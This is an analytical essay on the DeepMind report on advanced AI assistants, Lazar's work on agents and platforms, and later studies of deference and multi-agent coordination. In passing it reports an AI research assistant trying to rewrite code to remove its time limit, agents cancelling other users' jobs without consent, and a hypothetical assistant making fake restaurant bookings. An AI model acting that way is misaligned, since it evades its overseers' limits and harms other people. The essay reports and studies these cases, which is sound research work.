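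The formula has a technical weakness. Unlike Nash's own solution, it depends on the scale used for each person's gains, because it subtracts a cost. Halving the unit used for Chloe's gains raises the product from 12 to 24, while the cost stays at 5. An agent would need a common scale for human benefits and computing costs, and Levine and her co-authors leave the detailed modelling of costs to later work.

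Their experiment uses a simpler method. They developed the prompts on 130 separate cases, then gave four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) 240 stories about AI agents, half easy and half hard. In the easy stories, breaking a rule would do serious harm for a small benefit. In the hard ones, it would do little harm and benefit everyone involved. They tested each model with four kinds of instruction: answer only yes or no, apply obvious rules, simulate a bargain, or first choose between rules and bargaining based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

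All the methods were almost perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, rule-following did badly and simulated bargaining was nearly perfect, but bargaining produced the most text, which was the measure of effort. Letting the model choose gave results in between, with high accuracy and less text than bargaining, and it helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most. Answering only yes or no took very little text and was fairly accurate, though less so on the hard cases.

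This shows that instructions can change how much effort a model spends. It is much weaker evidence that the models reached the right moral answers. The authors set the correct answers themselves, and in every hard case the correct answer was to break the rule. Under the bargaining instructions, the model also had to treat whatever the bargainers agreed on as the moral answer, so the instructions themselves partly account for a high score on that method.

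A deeper objection is that Chloe never agreed to anything. In the story, she definitely wants the project to succeed, but a real assistant would have to guess, on behalf of a director who wants the email. A shopping platform could use the same method to work out what fee its customers "would accept". Levine and her co-authors value contractualism because it stops one party from imposing its view on the rest, but a party that runs the simulation alone could do that again. They do say that some situations call for real negotiation, but leave open how an agent should recognise them.

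### Work on moral competence

The method also relies on a model identifying whose interests are at stake. This ability had impressed Lazar in the supermarket example, and *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, tries to measure it. Most earlier tests checked whether a model's verdict matched people's. This paper instead assesses whether the model identifies the morally relevant features, weighs them, connects them to reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and detects missing information.

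On standard short stories, models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics. But such stories leave out most irrelevant detail, and Kilov and his co-authors conclude that current tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. This matters for the shopping assistant, which may miss the fact that a machine is dangerous to small children because that fact appears among hundreds of reviews about noise and delivery times.

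Their own test is also limited because, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), it scores models against a baseline set by ethicists. The paper proposes examining the structure of a model's judgements without any human baseline. This would avoid having to choose the experts, though a model could presumably be coherent and still have bad values.

Lazar lists among his publications for 2026 the Kilov paper; "Beyond Verdicts", a conference paper on the same subject, written with Aaron Snoswell and Daniel Kilov; and "Using LLMs to Advance Democratic Values", written with Lorenzo Manuali. He has also submitted the final manuscript of *The Algorithmic City*, which will include responses from four other scholars.

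### Method

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* and Lazar's own work are both examples of anticipatory ethics, which Lazar defends at length in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). He thinks it is especially useful when a technology is advancing fast, can go quickly from research to wide use, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. Critics say that such work spreads hype, distracts from present harms and makes bad predictions. Lazar responds by proposing that ethicists stay within a "technological horizon". They consider plausible extensions of today's systems, assume that today's institutions stay roughly as they are, and ask which features of the technology make particular harms or benefits more likely, so they don't have to predict how everything will turn out.

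The approach explains why Lazar pays so much attention to platforms. If today's economy stays in place, a capable shopping assistant will probably come from a company that already runs a marketplace or a search engine. The report instead starts with how the assistant should treat its user and others, so it is far more useful for distinguishing an honest recommendation for a washing machine from a manipulative one.

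Lazar also wants ethicists to propose things to build, and complains that academic reviewers are more lenient with speculation about harms than with such proposals. His agent advocates are one such proposal, but they fit his method awkwardly because he assumes present institutions when he predicts platform agents, then asks for new institutions to prevent them. This is consistent if the horizon limits only forecasts, but it makes his remedies more speculative than his diagnosis.

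### Control and legitimate power

The report's safeguards mostly leave the developer in charge and are meant to improve the developer's behavior through testing, published evidence, audits and regulation. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want to take control of the assistant away from the platform altogether.

The difference is clearest when the platform behaves well. Suppose its assistant finds the best washing machine at the lowest price, explains its choice, protects the buyer's data and carries no advertising. This assistant is hard to fault on the report's four-party account, because nobody gains disproportionately at anyone else's expense. Gabriel and Keeling could still ask whether the assistant's principles came from a fair process, so the report's ethics covers more than how well people are treated.

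Lazar's worry would remain even if the principles were excellent, because the platform could change the assistant next month and the buyers and sellers who had come to depend on it could do little about it. Kapoor and his co-authors say that people who can deal with each other only through a self-interested go-between are subject to its arbitrary power. They add that developers can use alignment techniques to enforce a platform's rules on users, whether or not those rules are legitimate. For example, an assistant that refuses to search a rival shop may be aligned with its developer's policy.

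Lazar's work is stronger than the report on this question. Good treatment that depends on a company's continued goodwill is insecure, and a buyer has reason to object to that before anything goes wrong.

But giving users control does not determine how their assistants should treat other people. Loyal assistants can still leave all their users worse off, as with the gym bookings, and Kapoor and his co-authors admit that agent advocates do not solve such problems. The paper with Levine and Gabriel comes closer to addressing them. Its authors hold that users should be able to steer their agents only within limits, which include not causing others severe harm and not blocking other people's agents from achieving their goals.

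Some decisions should also stay with people, even if their agents are perfectly loyal. In their work on agents and democracy, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) think that agents could help citizens understand complicated issues, detect manipulation and organise against companies or governments. But they argue that setting the political agenda, forming a collective will and making the final choice lose their worth if people outsource them, unlike buying a washing machine, where most people want only the machine.

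### Influence and resemblance

The report has had little documented influence on Lazar's work. *Frontier AI Ethics* does not cite it, but that means little because the essay was posted in the same month as the report. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar cite it as one of six sources for their definition of an agent, but their argument about platforms does not draw on it. The paper on recommenders instead cites later work on AI agents by Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

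The link to Gabriel's own philosophy is stronger. Levine and her co-authors do not cite the report, but they cite his 2020 paper on values and alignment and his 2025 paper with Keeling when they present the case for contractualism. They first posted their paper in June 2025, around the time of Lazar's post at Google DeepMind, and a revised version gives his affiliations as Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. The paper has so many authors that one can't tell which ideas came from Lazar or from Gabriel.

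Other similarities, such as the concern about companions and the advice that an agent should check with its user, may have arisen independently. Even the shared method has an older source, since Lazar takes the term "anticipatory ethics" from a 2011 work by Johnson.

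## How was the report received, and how have its concerns held up?

Google DeepMind's researchers first shared the report with the news site Axios, which covered it on 19 April 2024. Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024) highlighted the four-party account of alignment and gave the example of an assistant designed to benefit its maker disproportionately. Gabriel told the site that an assistant might give people advice they like instead of good advice, which raises the harder question of how anyone knows what is good for a person.

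The Decoder's *Google DeepMind researchers call for limits on AI that mimics humans* led with the danger that users will become too attached to a human-like system. The headline is firmer than the article, which says only that restricting human-like features could help.

Maynard, in *Are we ready to navigate the complex ethics of advanced AI assistants?*, called the report "essential reading" for anyone developing or deploying such systems. A TIME profile of Gabriel described it as perhaps the most comprehensive look yet, from inside a leading AI company, at the limits that more autonomous AI should have. Both praised its breadth more than any particular argument. Wegner (2024) posted a link to the report on LessWrong, a forum known for long debates about AI risk, but the post received no comments.

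The fullest discussion came in July, when Hendrix (2024) interviewed Gabriel and Shannon Vallor for the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. Vallor, one of the report's few authors from outside Google, gave an example of an assistant that serves its user while harming society. Someone asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner, and the assistant books a table, then makes 50 more bookings under fake names so that the room will be empty. The request was innocent, and the user might never have thought of fulfilling it this way.

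Axios, The Decoder and Hendrix don't mention Lazar, as one would expect in coverage of a report that 57 other people wrote.

### Later use

On 17 June 2024, Stanford University held a one-day workshop with Google DeepMind on the report and related research. Attendance was by invitation only, according to the announcement, *The Ethical and Societal Implications of Agentic AI Systems* (2024), from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the published summary, *Beyond Intelligence*, names no speakers. Whether Lazar attended is unknown.

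Many participants agreed that agents should carry some identification, perhaps through a register that would let regulators trace an agent to a person and give the agent a reputation to protect. The paper on agent infrastructure that Lazar co-wrote the next year has a similar aim. Some participants also asked whether anyone should build such agents at all.

In February 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects classifications of AI risks, featured the report as its twenty-fourth framework. The repository's summary reduces the report to 20 risks under three headings. The list is easy to use, but it mostly omits who gains from each kind of misalignment, which was the point of the four-party account.

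The lead authors also developed parts of the report further. According to its chapter on relationships, a good relationship with an assistant should benefit the user, respect their autonomy, show care and support a flourishing life. Manzini, Keeling and Gabriel defended the same four values in a conference paper later in 2024, and returned to them in a *Nature* comment written with James Evans of the University of Chicago.

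By the time Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues wrote *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), they could cite some real cases. An Air Canada chatbot had mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and a tribunal ruled that the airline had to honour the offer. An AI research assistant facing a strict time limit had tried to rewrite the code to remove it.

The comment makes more definite recommendations than the report. It suggests, as a starting point, that an agent should never do anything that would be illegal for its user. It also recommends that developers run long-term studies of users, including randomised trials, and raises the possibility of "regulatory agents" that would monitor other agents. Like the coverage of the report, it does not mention Lazar.

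### A developer studying its own products

Google wanted to build and sell the kind of system its researchers were examining. Hendrix points out that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promoted AI agents at the company's annual product event a few weeks after the report came out. Google also included research on the dangers of assistants in its marketing. Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), an interview published in a product newsletter that March, opens with a list of the company's new agent products.

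Gabriel's defence in the conversation with Hendrix is that developers learn before others what a technology may look like, so they have a responsibility to think through its consequences. This is a good reason for a company to do such research, but not for anyone else to rely only on that research.

Vallor was more critical of the industry. She told Hendrix that commercial incentives in AI are "misaligned with the outcomes that we're seeking", and that talk of what "we" should choose hides the fact that a few governments and large corporations do most of the choosing. She wanted power spread more widely, so that people could influence decisions as well as express their views. Her concern is close to the question Lazar and Nelson had asked in *Science* about who sets the terms of AI safety, which the report does little to answer.

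The report lists several ways developers can wrong users and society and argues that their internal safeguards are not enough, so the conflict of interest does not seem to have softened its criticism of them. It is easier to suspect an influence on the proposed remedies, which mostly leave the developer in charge.

It may also show in Gabriel's optimism about the market. He told Hendrix that a technology focused on a flattering assistant that gives people exactly what they want would not have "any real long-term viability". But the report's own example of a fitness assistant shows how a company could profit by keeping users engaged against their own interests, and nothing in it suggests that the business would fail.

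The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants acknowledges that affected groups did not participate directly in the research. This makes Vallor's complaint harder to answer, because the people with the least say over assistants also had little say in the study of them. The report also acknowledges that some risks will appear only when assistants are widely used. Any speculative method has this limitation, but it shrinks as evidence arrives.

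Researchers have begun to study the report's claims about influence, coordination and dependence, which are partly predictions. No experiment could confirm the four-party account, because it is a standard for judging assistants.

### Do people defer to their assistants?

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Such work involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

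If every option was equally likely to be the favoured one, an agent with no influence would have matched the analysts' choices at most half the time. The actual rate was much higher, even though the analysts had the training to disagree. The agent's preference was chosen at random, so it carried no information about which option was better. This supports the report's warning that people may trust an assistant more than they should, and its view that influence deserves study even when everything the assistant says is true.

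The trial is weaker evidence about manipulation. An agent that gives honest reasons for a defensible choice is using rational persuasion, which is usually acceptable by the report's standards. The sample is also small, and analysts at work differ from the lonely or anxious users who are the report's main concern.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a much larger study of ordinary use, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find out how often the model undermined people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It reported that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. Conversation records can show that a person deferred to the model, but unlike the trial, they can't show what the person would have decided alone.

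Both studies examine how people interact with an assistant, one of the levels of evaluation that were neglected in 2024, according to the report. In both, a developer is studying its own product. Few outsiders could have analysed those conversations, which gives some support to Gabriel's argument, but the company also decides which questions the analysis will address.

### What happens when everyone has an assistant?

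*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something close to the gym-booking problem, using simulated users who shared a scarce resource. In separate settings, researchers' agents drew on the same computing budget, programmers' agents competed to get code into a release, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arranged a group order or booking.

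Paliskara and her co-authors compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. They used 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement, and up to five models. The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable result. The clinic row is the percentage of cases in which the agents booked the urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

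| Setting | Opus 5: one shared agent | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one shared agent | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

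These results support the report's conclusion, but mostly for a different reason from the one its authors emphasise. At the gym, the trouble was that every assistant pursued its own user's advantage. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group orders, the ordering agent had nearly always been sent the special request, but it often placed the order before the message arrived.

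In the computing setting, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, between about four and seven times per run. This behaviour looks the most selfish, yet the group usually scored higher in runs with such interference than in runs of the same scenario without it. Some users still lost work they had asked for, so a good total can hide the kind of wrong the four-party account is meant to identify.

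Hughes and his co-authors had doubted that anyone could write in advance all the rules that assistants would need. Rules can still work very well. At the clinic, three instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's original score. One was not to send urgent patients away with an alternative to a same-day visit. But Paliskara and colleagues found that different settings needed different fixes. For the group orders, blocking the agent from checking out until it had read its messages made 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 45.5% for trying again. Putting one agent in charge of checkout did about as well as trying again.

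A single agent that serves everyone, the arrangement that did best without special help, also gives great power to whoever runs it. This is Lazar's political objection to platform agents. The experiment gives some reason to accept that power, though the clinic result suggests that users may not have to.

A trial with real people found fewer problems. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for five minutes about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for them. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about their users. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

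When the researchers reran the trades with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. This bears on the report's concern about unequal access. Book swaps between colleagues are a low-stakes test, but if the same holds for rents or salaries, people who can afford a better model will get better terms, and careful instructions won't make up the difference.

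### When the company fails

Character.AI is a more extreme case than Replika, because the company failed and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chatbots acted as friends, therapists and romantic partners, often for teenagers, and earlier that year it settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the startup tried to hide who was behind a newly formed bidder for its app and user data until a judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors. The attorneys general of 42 states opposed the sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

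That bidder won the auction. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, while The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives only the cash portion. The company says the service will continue under its new owner. In early December, the sale still needed court approval.

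The case strongly supports the report's claim that people can come to depend on a company over which they have no comparable power. Users had no say in choosing their companions' new owner, and might not have known who it was without the judge's order. The case also exposes a weakness in the report's remedy of giving developers duties of care, since a bankrupt developer may be unable to fulfil them. Here, the pressure to protect users came from state officials.

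The service is due to stay open, so the bankruptcy does not yet show what happens to users when a companion disappears. It also does not test the report's concern about practical dependence, because Character.AI mainly offered conversation.

The proposals in the *Nature* comment fit the case better than a general duty of care does. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues wanted developers to tell users how long a service is likely to last and to let them take their data elsewhere. A user who could move a companion's history to another service would have less to fear from an auction.
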